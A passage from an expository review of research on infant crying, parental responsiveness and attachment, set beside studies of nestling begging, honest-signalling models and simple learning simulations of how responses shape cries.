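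It could also reconcile some of the conflicting findings. Landau reported in 1982 that Bedouin babies, whose mothers carried them all the time and supposedly answered every small sound, fussed more than babies in comparison groups. Ainsworth replied that even the most responsive Baltimore mothers had not answered little fusses so quickly, though they rarely failed to answer loud and prolonged crying. If so, the "always respond promptly" rule was based on mothers who did not always respond promptly to little fusses.

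Hubbard and van IJzendoorn thought of the hypothesis after seeing their data, which cannot test it because they had pooled all cries lasting at least five seconds. They therefore could not check whether ignoring fusses had a different effect from ignoring screams. They said a proper test would need experiments that separate the types of cry. They advised parents, until such experiments are done, to trust their intuition over premature scientific advice, including the slogan that prompt responses cannot spoil a baby.

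### "Cry it out" in Britain and Canada

Almost thirty years later, Bilgin and Wolke asked a simpler question of a larger sample in *Parental use of 'cry it out' in infants* (2020). They followed 178 babies from three hospitals in the east of England, 73 of them born very early or very small. At term and at 3, 6 and 18 months, mothers said whether they had ever tried leaving the baby to cry it out. The researchers grouped the answers as never or once, a few times, or often. Mothers also reported how long the baby had fussed or cried the day before and, except at 6 months, how many times.

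Leaving babies to cry became more common with age. At term, 63 per cent of mothers were in the "never or once" group, but by 18 months only about a third were. Babies left to cry a few times or often at term cried slightly less often at three months. Those left a few times at term, or often at three months, cried for slightly less time at 18 months. All these links were weak, with standardised coefficients between −0.17 and −0.22. Because the researchers had run many tests, they applied a correction that requires stronger evidence for each one. Only the link between "a few times" at term and shorter crying at 18 months remained statistically significant.

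This result is odd. If leaving newborns to cry taught them to cry less, the effect should appear at three or six months and be stronger in babies whose parents did it often. Crying duration showed neither pattern, though only 13 mothers had often left their babies to cry at term, too few to say much about them. Chance is a reasonable explanation. So is an unmeasured difference between families, because the researchers controlled for income, prematurity, birth order and previous crying but could not control for everything that makes a parent wait.

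Bilgin and Wolke found no link with attachment at 18 months or with the children's behaviour, which they measured by both observation and questionnaire.

Critics doubted that the study could support such a reassuring message. Davis and Kramer (2021), in *Does 'cry it out' really have no adverse effects on attachment?*, objected to its statistical power and some of its analytical choices, and feared that parents would change their behaviour in response to overstated claims. PsyPost's *Psychologists clash over the safety and effects of the cry it out parenting strategy* also reports their objections that the researchers merged different kinds of insecure attachment, which could hide a problem specific to one of them, and that they never defined "cry it out". One mother might have pictured leaving the baby alone in a crib, and another sitting beside a fussing baby.

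Bilgin and Wolke (2021), in *Response to commentary by Davis and Kramer*, calculated that they would have needed 183 infants for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap of 20 percentage points in secure attachment, and they had 178. They observed almost no gap, with 67.6 per cent of infants secure where mothers had not left them to cry by three months and 67.3 per cent where mothers had. They conceded that the study was too small to detect a gap of ten points or to compare types of insecurity.

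Both sides have a point. The usual margin of error on that comparison is about 14 percentage points either way, so the study makes a large harm unlikely but gives little evidence about a small one. The complaint about merging is stronger. Of the 58 insecure infants, 42 were disorganised and only eight were avoidant. Avoidance is the pattern to look for if ignored babies learn to hide distress, and eight cases are far too few to study it.

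Bilgin and Wolke also counted three studies, with 365 pairs in total, that found no link between leaving babies to cry and attachment, and one study, with 26 pairs, that did. This is a fair reply to the claim that most evidence shows harm. But several studies that each fail to find an effect do not prove there is none, especially when one used a microphone to time mothers' responses and the other two asked mothers a single question.

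The third study in the count, the Canadian *Parental Use of "Cry Out" in a Community Sample* (Giesbrecht, Letourneau and colleagues, 2020), examined attachment in a subsample, which Bilgin and Wolke put at 137 pairs. Among the 1,668 mothers who answered the question, those who began delaying their responses in the first three months had babies who were already crying more often. By 12 months these babies cried less at bedtime than the babies of mothers who started later. The delay may have helped, but babies who cry unusually often at first also have the most room to improve, and their parents have the most reason to try something new.

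All observational studies have to account for how much crying changes on its own. In *Crying in !Kung San Infants*, Barr, Konner and colleagues describe how crying usually increases during the first weeks, peaks in the second month and declines in the third and fourth. A parent who changes tactics at eight weeks will therefore probably see less crying, whatever the new tactic is.

### Trials that made mothers more responsive

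Bilgin and Wolke thought a randomised trial of leaving babies to cry would be impossible, because parents would not let a researcher decide how they responded. Researchers can, however, randomly assign mothers to receive help in responding better. Van den Boom (1994) did this in *The Influence of Temperament and Mothering on Attachment and Exploration*, choosing babies who seemed likely to have trouble. She tested 588 newborns from lower-class Dutch families to find 100 first-borns who became upset quickly and intensely, then assigned half of the mothers and babies to a programme offering this help and half to a control group.

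In her earlier observations, mothers of irritable babies tended to withdraw gradually. Once the baby stopped crying, they kept interaction to a minimum to avoid setting off more crying. They overlooked smiles and contented noises, and much of their contact with the baby centred on crying.

The programme was three home visits of about two hours each, made when the baby was between six and nine months old. During everyday routines, Van den Boom coached each mother to notice a signal, interpret it, choose a suitable response and carry it out well. If the baby cried, they looked for soothing that suited that baby, since some liked close contact and others did not. Mothers also practised playing with the baby when it was content and keeping quiet when it looked away.

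At nine months, observers who did not know which families had received the programme found large differences. The coached mothers were more responsive, and their babies fussed and cried less, were more sociable, explored more and were better at soothing themselves. The observers recorded behaviour every six seconds, so the result reflects how much the babies fussed and cried more than how many separate bouts they had.

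At 12 months, 31 of the 50 infants in the programme group were securely attached, compared with 11 of the 50 untreated controls. (Van den Boom's text gives the control figure as 28 per cent, but the counts in her table make it 22.) Of the controls, 26 were avoidant, turning away from their mothers at reunion, against 12 in the programme group. The controls had been among the most easily upset newborns in the area, and earlier research had suggested that irritable babies would tend to become resistant, the pattern with the most open distress, rather than avoidant.

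Random assignment makes this trial much better evidence of cause than any correlation from Baltimore or Leiden. But it is a single trial in an unusual group, and van den Boom delivered every session herself, so another coach might get weaker results. It also does not isolate the effect of promptness, because the mothers learned both to answer crying more appropriately and to respond when the baby was not crying, and either change could have reduced the crying.

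Van den Boom warned against concluding that more responsiveness is always better. She thought a fairly high level might be essential, but that ignoring some signals could help a baby become self-reliant and learn to share its mother with others. Hubbard and van IJzendoorn had already suggested that irritable babies might be a special case. Parents of an easy baby have time to answer everything, but mothers of irritable babies have so much severe distress to deal with that they have little time left for fusses. Helping these mothers respond more would therefore mostly mean answering cries that need an answer.

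Trials with younger babies have been less encouraging. Bilgin and Wolke cite randomised studies in which carrying babies more, or advising parents to respond more, did not reduce crying in the early months. They also report that up to 40 per cent of crying in the first three months is inconsolable however responsive the care. Taubman's colic study is an exception. Rapid responses seemed to help, but the study relied on parents' reports. Van den Boom's programme may have worked partly because it began at six months, after the early peak in crying.

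What a parent does after arriving may matter more for attachment than how quickly they arrive. The Swaddle's *Your Baby Will Be Fine Even If You're Not Always 'On' With Them* reports a study of 83 low-income mothers and babies in which Woodhouse and her team concluded that security depended less on an immediate response than on soothing the baby until it was calm. They linked insecurity to responses such as turning the baby away from the mother's chest before it had stopped crying, rough handling and scolding. Measuring only the time from the cry to the mother's first response would not capture any of these behaviours.

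Recent writers still emphasise how a response fits the signal. Hutchings, Williams and Leijten (2025), in a correction to *Attachment, behavior problems and interventions*, state that contingent responses, which they regard as reinforcement, predict secure attachment better than parenting that does not depend on what the baby has just done. They interpret the evidence as learning theorists but, much like Ainsworth, expect contingent care to produce security.

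New recording methods may help with the timing problem that troubled the Baltimore observers. *Variation in Everyday Maternal Sensitivity Predicts Infants' Real-Time Physiological Regulation* (2026) comes from a group that records babies at home with small wearable devices, in some studies for 24 hours with no researcher present. The group also tracks a heart-rate measure of how the baby's nervous system regulates arousal, which drops when a baby starts to cry and shows a healthier pattern when the caregiver then holds the baby. Researchers can now follow both the cry and the baby's physical state moment to moment, which neither the Baltimore nor the Leiden observers could do. Nobody has yet used such recordings to repeat the test that Bell and Ainsworth asked for, over a whole year and with the two kinds of crying kept separate.

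## How much a learned signal says about need

The studies in Baltimore, Leiden and Britain measured how much babies cried, but not how closely the crying followed hunger or pain, because nobody knew how hungry each baby was at any given moment. Biologists can study this more easily in nestlings, which beg by gaping, stretching their necks and calling. A researcher who controls a nestling's meals can compare its begging with its hunger.

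### Why exaggeration might not pay

Robert Trivers explained in *Parent-Offspring Conflict* (1974) why young animals might be expected to exaggerate their need. A parent is equally related to all its offspring, but a chick is only half as related to a full sibling as to itself. If one more worm would raise a chick's chance of survival by 6 percentage points and lower its sibling's by 8, the parent does better to withhold it. For the chick, the sibling's loss counts half, so it gains 6 and loses only 4, and selection favours asking. In general, parent and chick disagree whenever the benefit to the chick is smaller than the cost to the sibling but larger than half of it.

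Yet hungry chicks usually do beg harder than fed ones, and parents respond. Charles Godfray's 1991 model showed how this could be stable even though parents cannot see hunger directly. *Escalated begging does not compromise nestling health* (Parejo-Pulido, Redondo and colleagues, 2025) calls this a differential benefit model. A given amount of begging reduces every chick's fitness equally, but a hungry chick gains more from the food. Suppose loud begging reduces fitness by 5 units and brings a meal that adds 10 for a hungry chick and 3 for a fed one. Begging loudly would leave the hungry chick 5 units better off and the fed one 2 units worse off, so only the hungry chick does it. In the full model, hunger varies continuously and begging rises with it, so a parent could work out exactly how hungry each chick is.

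The hungry chick in this example loses 5 units by signalling honestly. Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023) argue in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs* that honest signals don't have to be costly, contrary to the Handicap Principle, which many biologists accepted. The fed chick stays quiet because loud begging would cost it 5 units. If loud begging cost the hungry chick nothing, the fed chick would still stay quiet, and neither chick would incur a cost.

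Their general result has the same logic. Let *z* be the amount of food that a chick's begging brings, and *ẑ* the amount the parent does best to give a chick in condition *q*. *B* is the benefit of the food to the chick, and *T*, the trade-off function, covers everything else that begging does to its fitness. When begging is honest, the sum of the two near *ẑ* is

*B* + *T* = *B*(*ẑ*) + *D*(*q*) − *ε*(*z* − *ẑ*)² + …

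where *ε* is positive. The squared term makes the chick worse off if it asks for more or less than *ẑ*. *D*(*q*) is what an honest chick loses or gains by signalling. A chick cannot change *D*(*q*) by begging differently, so it has no effect on whether honesty is stable, and it can be a loss, zero or even a gain. Számadó, Samu and Takács (2022), in *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling*, similarly attribute honesty to the potential cost of cheating.

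According to *One problem, too many solutions*, Nöldeke and Samuelson showed that in Godfray's own version of the model, an honest chick's signalling cost is proportional to the parent's cost of feeding it, and that the proportion depends only on relatedness. The result depends on the assumption that a chick's condition does not affect its cost of begging.

The evidence that begging harms chicks is mixed. Parejo-Pulido and colleagues varied how much starling nestlings had to beg while holding food constant, and found no damage to the nestlings' health. *A Long-Term Experimental Study Demonstrates the Costs of Begging* reports harm that did not appear over the short term. If extra begging does a chick little direct harm, something else must deter exaggeration. One candidate is the loss to its siblings, since food that one chick eats cannot feed another. The deterrent may also be weak, and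 begging only roughly honest.

### Separating and pooling

An equilibrium is a state in which neither the parent nor the chick would do better by changing only its own behaviour. In a separating equilibrium, hungry chicks beg and fed chicks stay quiet, so the parent can tell them apart. In a pooling equilibrium, hungry and fed chicks behave alike, so the parent learns nothing about hunger from their begging.

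A signal can also fall between these extremes. *Effectiveness of multi-component, dynamic begging displays as honest signals of nestling hunger* (Redondo and Parejo-Pulido, 2026) describes partial pooling, in which desperate and moderately needy chicks beg in the same way while healthy ones do not. A parent could then pick out the healthy chicks but not the desperate ones. In a hybrid equilibrium, needy chicks always beg and less needy chicks sometimes do, so begging makes it more likely that a chick is needy but doesn't prove it.

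Biologists also use "attention-seeking display" for a display that evolved mainly to make the parent look, rather than to indicate how hungry the chick is. A chick that used such a display only when hungry would still be signalling honestly in the sense used here, though crudely.

### Equal hunger, different begging

These models generally treat the link between hunger and begging as a product of natural selection, but a chick's own experience can change that link within hours. *Experimental evidence for offspring learning in parent-offspring communication* (Kedar, Rodríguez-Gironés and colleagues, 2001) reports an experiment with hand-reared house sparrows. The researchers fed one group when the chicks begged weakly, and the other only when they begged intensely and for a long time. Both groups received the same amount of food each day and grew at the same rate. In later tests at equal hunger,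 the chicks that had needed to beg hard begged more.

Kedar and colleagues also found that hungry chicks in natural nests tended to adopt postures like those that had previously brought them food. This is weaker evidence of learning, because a chick that is often very hungry will beg hard, and so get much of its food while begging hard, even if it has learned nothing.

*Feeding experience and relative size modify the begging strategies of nestlings* (Rodríguez-Gironés, Zúñiga and Redondo, 2002) repeated the test with 52 magpie chicks and 12 great spotted cuckoos, which grow up in other birds' nests. The researchers housed the chicks in pairs, one large and one small, and visited each pair between one and four times an hour. One chick received most of its hourly portion at the first visit and the other its portion at the last, so the second chick often had to beg several times for its food.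 They then tested both chicks 30, 60 and 150 minutes after a meal.

Chicks that had needed to persist begged for longer, but the effect depended on size. A large magpie that had needed to persist begged for longer than its small nest-mate, whereas a small one begged for about as long as its large nest-mate. The cuckoos showed the same pattern, although Rodríguez-Gironés and colleagues considered a sample of 12 only indicative. The feeding schedule also affected the magpies' growth, so their needs may not have been as well matched as the sparrows'. The difference in begging remained after adjusting for body condition and food intake.

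Cuckoos begged for longer than magpies overall, as expected from Trivers's argument. A cuckoo is unrelated to its foster parents and often to its nest-mates, so it has less to lose by taking their food.

Experience may also alter the sound of begging. In *Parental influence on begging call structure in zebra finches (Taeniopygia guttata)*, Villain, Boucaud and colleagues (2015) placed 52 zebra finch chicks with foster parents. Chicks raised by Bengalese finches developed higher-pitched calls than those raised by zebra finches, and differences in growth did not explain this. The foster parents may have responded to some calls more readily with food, but the chicks may also have imitated the sounds around them.

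Begging shaped by learning can still reflect hunger. If one sparrow chick begs harder than its sibling at every level of hunger, a parent familiar with both can allow for the difference. Kedar and colleagues suggest that parents may somehow have to filter out such learned differences. Rodríguez-Gironés and colleagues point out that a chick's size could help them do this, provided that small chicks in different nests have similar experiences. But a parent cannot correct for a chick that begs at full intensity whether hungry or fed, because its begging no longer varies with hunger.

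### The information in a cry

An example with invented figures shows how much information a signal can lose in this way. Suppose 50 of 100 infants are in need at a given moment, and 90 per cent of those in need cry, as do 10 per cent of the others. Then 45 infants in need and 5 not in need are crying, so a cry indicates need with probability 45/50, or .90.

Now suppose that attention has taught more infants to cry when they need nothing, raising the rate among those infants from 10 to 70 per cent. Forty-five infants in need and 35 others are now crying. The probability that a crying infant is in need falls to 45/80, or .56, only slightly above the .50 a parent would have guessed without listening.

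Information theory measures the loss in bits. If the probability of need is *p*, the parent's uncertainty is

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

This is 1 bit when need and no need are equally likely, and 0 when the parent is certain. The information in the signal is the average fall in uncertainty once the parent knows whether the infant is crying. In the first case it is 1 − *H*(.90), or .53 bits, because silence leaves the parent exactly as certain as a cry does. In the second case, 80 per cent of infants cry and the rest are silent, which gives

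1 − [.80 × *H*(.56) + .20 × *H*(.25)] ≈ .05 bits

The third row of the table adds a group whose members mostly keep quiet when in need.

| Case | Cry when in need | Cry when not in need | Probability of need after a cry | Probability of need after silence | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crying follows need | 90% | 10% | .90 | .10 | .53 bits |
| Attention raises other crying | 90% | 70% | .56 | .25 | .05 bits |
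| Infants hide need | 30% | 10% | .75 | .44 | .05 bits |

In the second case, infants in need cry exactly as often as before, so a researcher who checked only whether they cry would find nothing wrong. Silence is now more informative than crying, because a quiet baby is probably fine, while a crying one may or may not be in need. Infants in the third case cry far less than those in the second, but their crying carries just as little information about need.

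The departure experiment tested only babies with no urgent need, so it cannot show how close real babies come to the second row. A parent can recover some of the lost information by checking the nappy or offering a feed, but a rater who cannot check a model's answer has to judge it from the answer alone.

### Begging in starlings

Redondo and Parejo-Pulido used this kind of measure on spotless starlings nesting in boxes in central Spain. They filmed 24 broods of six-day-old chicks during the morning feeding peak and scored each chick's posture from 0, not begging, to 4, fully stretched. They also took two chicks from each of 25 nests into a laboratory and tested them 30, 60 and 90 minutes after a meal.

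In the wild broods, chicks stretched higher and begged sooner the longer they had gone without food. Of the 33 earlier studies the researchers reviewed, 32 had also found that posture rises with hunger. But observing a chick's posture reduced uncertainty about the time since its last meal by only 2.4 to 2.6 per cent. Adding the order in which the chicks began to beg raised this to between 3.3 and 4.1 per cent. The paper's abstract gives less than 5 per cent for posture and calls together, although the researchers analysed calls only in the laboratory.

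A dependable correlation can carry this little information because chicks adopt the same posture at very different levels of hunger. The ranges of deprivation time for two postures overlapped by 76 per cent on average. Posture was most useful at the extremes, since a chick that did not beg had probably eaten recently and a fully stretched one had probably waited longest. Intermediate postures did not reliably indicate intermediate hunger. Laboratory chicks usually reached their highest posture at once and then sank back, so many of the lower postures were just the end of a display.

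Some measures of how long the laboratory chicks held a posture appeared much more informative, removing between 42 and nearly 100 per cent of the uncertainty about hunger. These figures are hard to believe, because hunger explained at most about 6 per cent of the variation in the same measures. The method probably inflated them. The researchers sorted each measure into percentiles, which leaves very few displays in each group, and a group containing one display will seem to predict that chick's hunger perfectly.

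Duration may still help in estimating hunger. When the researchers trained a program to estimate hunger and tested it on displays it had not seen, most of the improvement came from how quickly the chick responded and how high it stretched, but total duration improved the estimates further. Parents would usually know the duration too late to use it in choosing which chick to feed. They delivered food on average about four seconds after entering the nest box, while a laboratory display lasted about 13 seconds.

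Starling parents may need only coarse information. They delivered a single feeding on about 94 per cent of visits, so they had to find a hungry chick rather than estimate exactly how long each had waited. They favoured chicks that begged first, were heavier or were in better positions. Redondo and Parejo-Pulido conclude that begging fits either a pooling system with a few broad categories or an attention-seeking display, but their data do not distinguish between the two.

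Time since the last meal is also an imperfect measure of need, because a chick's need depends on its size and on how much it ate at that meal. The wild chicks ate about every 17 minutes, so few can have been very hungry. Some of the remaining variation may come from the kind of learning Kedar and colleagues found, but the study did not test for it.

### What human cries convey

Early researchers thought a listener could tell why a baby was crying from the sound alone. *The significance of an infant's cry* describes work from the 1960s in which trained nurses distinguished cries of pain, hunger, birth and joy. Researchers have also reported high accuracy for more recent computer programs, but often using small collections of cries that mixed babies of very different ages or might have included the same baby in both training and testing.

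In *Infant cries convey both stable and dynamic information about age and identity*, Lockhart-Bouron, Anikin and colleagues (2023) collected a much larger set, 39,201 cries, by recording 24 babies at home in several 48-hour sessions between the ages of 15 days and three and a half months. They classified each cry as hunger, discomfort or isolation according to what the parent did to stop it. A program trained on some sessions and tested on others identified the cause 36 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent by chance. The same approach identified the crying baby 28 per cent of the time, against about 4 per cent by chance, so the recordings did contain usable information.

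Adults could not reliably identify why a baby was crying either, even after practising on the same baby's cries. In one experiment, 102 adults heard 69 cries and learned the recorded cause of each before the test.

The labels were imperfect, which could have hidden a real difference. Feeding may quieten a lonely baby, and the cause the parents suspected matched the action that worked in only 75 per cent of cases. The researchers also analysed short individual cries without measuring loudness, so they could have missed information in the rhythm or build-up of a longer bout. Even so, if hunger and isolation sound alike, a parent cannot tell expressive from operant crying by sound.

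Pain is easier to hear in a cry. Lockhart-Bouron and colleagues had excluded pain cries because their home recordings contained only 95 of them. In *Pain cues override identity cues in baby cries*, Corvin, Fauchon and colleagues (2024) compared the cries of 22 two-month-olds during a vaccination with their cries while their parents bathed, dressed or undressed them. Average pitch did not differ reliably, but the vaccination cries were noisier and varied more in pitch.

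Pain also made the babies harder to tell apart. For the 18 babies with enough recordings, a program identified the right baby with an average probability of 42 per cent from discomfort cries, but only 14 per cent from pain cries. Part of that gap may be due to having only four recorded sequences of pain cries per baby. Corvin and colleagues suggest that failing to signal distress would be worse for a baby than being hard to recognise.

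These results fit the "graded cry" hypothesis, which holds that the sound of a cry reflects how distressed the baby is, whatever the cause. Lockhart-Bouron and colleagues cite evidence that cries become rougher as distress rises, and that parents can separate pain from mild discomfort but do much worse when two causes produce similar distress. In *The GIVE Database*, Mauchand, Lorenzini and colleagues (2026) review studies in which adults largely agreed about how distressed a cry sounded. However, listeners could agree and still be wrong if they were all responding to the same misleading roughness.

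Differential responsiveness depends on parents hearing how severe a baby's distress is, and the acoustic evidence suggests that they often can. It would work less well if the baby had learned, like the sparrows that had to beg hard for food, that only intense signals bring a response.

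## Why a quick response can teach quieter signals

A parent who comes only when a baby screams rewards screaming. According to LibreTexts, learning theorists predict that a parent who always comes at once rewards crying even more, though this may not follow.

That prediction treats crying as a single behaviour. Many bouts build from a whimper to steady fussing to a full cry, and reinforcement mainly strengthens whatever the baby was doing just before the response. A parent who arrives after ten seconds may reinforce a whimper, while one who arrives after three minutes reinforces a full cry. Both parents have reinforced crying, but only the first has given the baby a chance to learn that a whimper is enough.

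A quick response can teach a baby to use quieter signals only if the baby whimpers before it cries loudly. A learner that goes straight to its loudest signal never finds out what response a quiet one would get.

### Hungry sparrows rewarded for begging less

In *Can hungry nestlings be trained to reduce their begging?*, Grodzinski, Erev and Lotem (2008) hand-fed pairs of house sparrow chicks in three experiments and tried to train some of them to beg less. In the first two experiments, these chicks got food mainly, or only, when they begged in a low posture. They did not lower their postures, even though low begging offered a high expected reward.

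Grodzinski and colleagues' explanation is that hunger largely sets a chick's posture. Hungry chicks stretched high, so they had little chance to discover that a low posture would have brought food. Withholding food may even have made this worse, since an unfed chick gets hungrier.

In the third experiment, the researchers fed these chicks regardless of their posture. The chicks begged less intensely as they filled up but were still fed, so they experienced low begging working for the first time. This treatment reduced their begging postures, whereas rewarding only the desired behaviour had failed.

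A full chick begs less even if it has learned nothing, so reduced begging is evidence of learning only when chicks are equally hungry. The earlier sparrow experiment compared equally hungry chicks and found that those that had been able to get food easily begged less.

Grodzinski and colleagues conclude that parents are unlikely to reduce begging simply by ignoring it, but might do so by attending to it as soon as possible. This may be compatible with the departure experiment, in which babies protested less once protests stopped bringing attention, because those babies were in good form and had no urgent need. Ignoring a signal may weaken it when the baby repeats it only for the response it brings, but may fail when the baby is signalling out of hunger.

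"As soon as possible" can mean soon after the begging begins or soon after the last meal. The starling chicks that Redondo and Parejo-Pulido tested in the laboratory rose almost at once to their highest posture, so even an instant response would usually reward intense begging. To reward a low posture, the parent would have to come soon after the last meal, before the chick was very hungry.

Human babies may be able to learn this way within weeks of birth. Zettersten, Foushee and Goddu (2025) point to evidence of both reinforcement learning and targeted crying at that age. *Can reinforcement learning explain variation in early infant crying?* (Lotem and Winkler, 2004) had already applied the idea to colic. It was a reply to Soltis, who interpreted colic as a signal of vigour and abnormally high-pitched crying as a signal of poor infant quality. Lotem and Winkler suggested that both might instead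 be unhelpful by-products of a generally useful process, in which infants adjust their crying to how responsive their parents are.

On that view, a baby could get stuck at loud crying, much as the hungry sparrows got stuck at high postures, even though no one benefits. The suggestion comes from a one-page commentary that did not test it. It fits Taubman's finding that colicky babies cried less when their parents answered quickly. It explains inconsolable crying less well, because a baby cannot learn that a quiet cry works if no cry does.

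### Six answers or 120 bouts

Some invented numbers show how much the starting point matters. Suppose that a parent's response is worth 1 to a baby and that crying loudly costs 0.3 in effort. A loud cry that always brings the parent is then worth 0.7. A quiet call costs nothing, but the baby has no experience of it working, so its value starts at 0. Each time the parent answers a quiet call, that value moves a fifth of the remaining distance towards 1. After *n* answers it is

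*V* = 1 − 0.8ⁿ

The first six answers to the quiet call raise its learned value to .20, .36, .49, .59, .67 and .74. After the sixth, its value is higher than the loud cry's, so a baby that uses the signal with the higher value will now call quietly.

A baby that starts quietly in only 5 per cent of bouts needs about 120 bouts, on average, to get six answers. A baby that always starts quietly, and whose parent answers at once, needs six bouts. At eight bouts a day, the first baby takes about two weeks and the second takes less than a day.

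The parent also has to be fairly reliable. Suppose the parent answers only half of the quiet calls, and each unanswered one moves the value of quiet calling a fifth of the way back towards 0. The value then hovers around .5 and passes .7 only after a lucky run of answered calls. Quiet calling stays ahead on average only if the parent answers more than 70 per cent of quiet calls. A parent who responds reliably to screams but inconsistently to whimpers will therefore tend to teach screaming.

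The effort penalty for loud crying is the least certain number in the example. If it were 0.1 instead of 0.3, a quiet call would need 11 answers to overtake loud crying, and the baby that rarely started quietly would need about 220 bouts. If it were zero, a quiet call would never overtake loud crying. Studies of birds don't clearly show what the figure should be. In an experiment by Parejo-Pulido and colleagues, starling chicks that begged more than three times as long as the others showed no harm, but Rodríguez-Gironés and colleagues cite work linking begging by magpie chicks to slower growth and a greater risk from predators.

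For a baby, the delay before someone comes may matter more than the effort of crying. If a cry takes three minutes to become loud enough to bring someone, the baby spends three more minutes in discomfort. A quiet call that worked right away would be better for the baby even if screaming took no effort.

The example also implies that a baby should switch to the quiet call if its loud cries are ignored, which is not what happened with the sparrows. An unanswered loud cry is worth −0.3, because the baby spends effort and gets nothing. If the loud cry's value moves a fifth of the way towards −0.3 each time, six unanswered cries in a row will bring it from .70 to about −.04, which is below the 0 of the untried quiet call. The sparrows did not make the equivalent switch, even when a low posture was the only one that brought food. The example assumes that the learner can freely choose how loudly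 to signal, and a hungry chick apparently cannot.

### Softer calls and more of them

A prompt response could teach a baby to call less intensely while raising the frequency of its calls. Intensity is how loud or forceful each call becomes, and frequency is the number of times the baby starts to call in a given period.

Sometimes the same baby needs nothing but would enjoy some company, which is worth 0.2 to it. Crying loudly would take 0.3 in effort, more than the company is worth. A quiet call takes no effort, so once the baby has learned that quiet calls work, it gains by calling for company as well as for food or relief from pain. The parent's prompt answers have made the baby's calls quieter, but have also made calling worthwhile for smaller things.

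Total crying could rise or fall, depending on how much shorter the bouts became. Even if it fell, a parent might find a dozen brief interruptions more tiring than a few long ones. Hubbard and van IJzendoorn thought that frequent, unpredictable crying could annoy caregivers more than long, predictable crying.

More frequent calls would also be less informative if many of the extra ones came when the baby needed nothing. The parent could recover some of that information by waiting to hear whether a call gets louder, since a baby in pain will probably not stop at a whimper. But a parent who always arrives at the first whimper never learns whether the call would have grown louder or faded.

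The experiments on chicks are a poor test of this risk, because in hand-feeding experiments the researchers largely decide how often a chick has occasion to beg. In the magpie study, they stimulated the chicks at every visit, so the chicks could beg longer or harder but had little opportunity to summon a feeder more often. A chick also has little use for more food once it is full, while a baby's wish for company may not fade so quickly.

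The departure experiment is the best evidence for the risk, since it showed that prompt attention can make protests more common. Whimpers and wails received the same score, so the experiment could not show whether attention also makes protests louder.

### What this could explain about infants

The distinction between intensity and frequency could explain some of the disagreement among the infant studies, though none of them set out to test this. The results that favoured the learning theorists were mostly about frequency, including the Leiden finding that babies whose mothers ignored more cries went on to cry less often. Bell and Ainsworth came to rely on duration, which is closer to intensity but not the same, since a baby can whimper for a long time.

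Some of the other Leiden results fit the idea. As the babies grew, their crying bouts became shorter but not less frequent. Hubbard and van IJzendoorn suggested that older babies use crying more efficiently, because a short bout is enough to get a response. Babies who had learned that quiet calls work would show the same change, but so would babies who were just maturing.

Hubbard and van IJzendoorn also found no significant correlation between the share of cries a mother ignored and how many minutes her baby cried. If prompt responses led to more bouts of crying but shorter ones, the two effects could cancel out in the total crying time. But with only 50 families, the lack of a correlation is weak evidence for that explanation.

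A comparison of first-born and second-born babies is weak evidence against the idea that ignoring cries makes babies cry less often. Mothers of second-borns ignored more crying in the first and third quarters, perhaps because they had another child to look after, but the two groups of babies showed no significant difference in how often they cried. With only 27 first-borns and 23 second-borns, the study could have missed a modest difference.

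Comparisons between societies are just as mixed. Landau's 1982 study, *Infant Crying and Fussing*, covered 96 boys aged 2 to 11 months from urban middle-class and lower-class homes, kibbutzim, Bedouin families and institutions. Observers watched each boy for the equivalent of a whole waking day. Where caregivers responded promptly to most crying and fussing, rates of both were higher, as would be expected if answering every small call encourages more of them.

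The same link appeared while the main caregiver was trying to make the baby smile. The explanation based on company doesn't fit this result well, because the baby already had company. The habit of fussing may have spread to situations where it was no longer needed, or the families may have differed in ways unrelated to promptness.

*Who Responds to Crying?* (Kruger and Konner, 2010) reports that among the !Kung San, hunter-gatherers of southern Africa, people responded to crying at a high rate, but infants cried little. Mothers responded to every bout that lasted at least 30 seconds, and in half of those cases one or more other people joined them. Other people handled a third of all crying bouts without the mother.

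!Kung infants spend an unusually large amount of time in contact with their mothers, so they may seldom need to call for company. But the Bedouin mothers in Landau's study carried their babies all the time too, so contact alone cannot explain why one group fussed more and the other cried little. Societies also differ in feeding, sleep and much else, and researchers differ in what they count as a fuss, so neither study can isolate the effect of a quick response.

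A better test would assign families at random and apply only to mild fussing, so that no baby in serious distress had to wait. One group of parents would respond to the first whimper. A second would wait a short, fixed time. A third would give as much company as the first, but at times unrelated to the baby's calls. Recordings would show how often the babies called, how loud each call became and how long it lasted.

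If the inference is right, babies in the first group should call more quietly than those in the second and more often than those in the third. If they called more often but just as loudly, that would support the simpler prediction from learning theory. If they called less often and more quietly than either other group, that would support the attachment theorists' explanation that babies who expect help have less reason to cry. The researchers would also need a separate measure of need, such as the time since the last feed, to tell whether any extra calls came when the baby needed little.

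### A simulated infant and three caregivers

Besides calling, real infants can go to the caregiver once they are able to move, and they sometimes calm down without help. *Simulating variation in infant-caregiver attachment using reinforcement learning* (Zhou, Doyle and colleagues, 2025) models an infant with both of these options. The simulated infant learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time.

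The infant moves along a line of ten cells, numbered 0 to 9, while the caregiver stays in cell 0. At each step the infant can go left, go right or stay put. Its state consists of its position, whether it is happy or distressed, and how long any distress has lasted. A happy infant earns more reward the farther it explores, but is also more likely to meet a hazard that makes it distressed. Distress carries a penalty that grows for 30 steps and then levels off. The distress ends when the caregiver comforts the infant in cell 0 or when the infant calms itself, which it does with a fixed probability at each step.

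The total reward at each step is

*R* = *α* × environmental reward + (1 − *α*) × social reward

The environmental reward is *β* times the reward for exploring when the infant is happy, and (1 − *β*) times the penalty for distress when it is not. A high *β* means the infant cares more about exploring than about avoiding distress. The social reward is 1 if the caregiver comforts a distressed infant, −1 if the caregiver punishes it, and 0 if the caregiver ignores it.

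Zhou and colleagues gave the caregiver one of three fixed policies, all of which affect the infant only in cell 0. A comforting caregiver always comforts the infant, while a punishing one always punishes it, which makes it distressed or keeps it so. An inconsistent caregiver has a 10 per cent chance of comforting the infant at each step and otherwise ignores it. They combined these policies with nine levels of self-soothing, from a 2 to a 20 per cent chance that the infant calms down by itself at each step, and ran each combination ten times, with 10,000 episodes of 500 steps per run.

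Infants with less than about a 9 per cent chance of calming themselves learned behaviour that resembled three attachment patterns.

| Caregiver | What the infant learned to do | Pattern it resembled |
|---|---|---|
| Comforting | Explore, return when distressed, and leave again as soon as comfort came | Secure |
| Inconsistent | Much the same, but with longer waits beside the caregiver when distressed | Resistant |
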